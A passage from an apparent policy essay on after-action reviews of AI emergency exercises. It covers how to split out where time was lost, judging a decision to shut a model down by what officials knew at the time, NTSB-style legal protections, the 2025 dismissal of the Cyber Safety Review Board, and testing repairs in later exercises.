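Halving the testing time would have saved four and a half hours, while settling the legal question beforehand could have saved a day. Without the breakdown of times, the government might well have spent its money on faster tests.

Reviewers also need to judge decisions by what people knew at the time. If officials saw a 30 percent chance that the report was right, shutting the model down was reasonable even if the report proved false. Officials who did nothing were lucky if no attack came. A review that praises them and blames those who shut the model down will teach future officials to wait. For the same reason, reviewers should examine false alarms and near misses as well as disasters.

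People speak more freely when a review can't be used to punish them. American law keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about the cause of an air crash out of lawsuits for damages, although other agencies can still investigate crimes. The board is also independent and permanent. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, which began examining major computer intrusions in 2022, could not compel evidence and had little protection from politics. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies.

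The review should give each repair an owner and a deadline, and the next exercise should test the repairs. That exercise should use a different emergency, such as a faulty model that stops bank lending, to check whether officials have learned only how to handle water plants.
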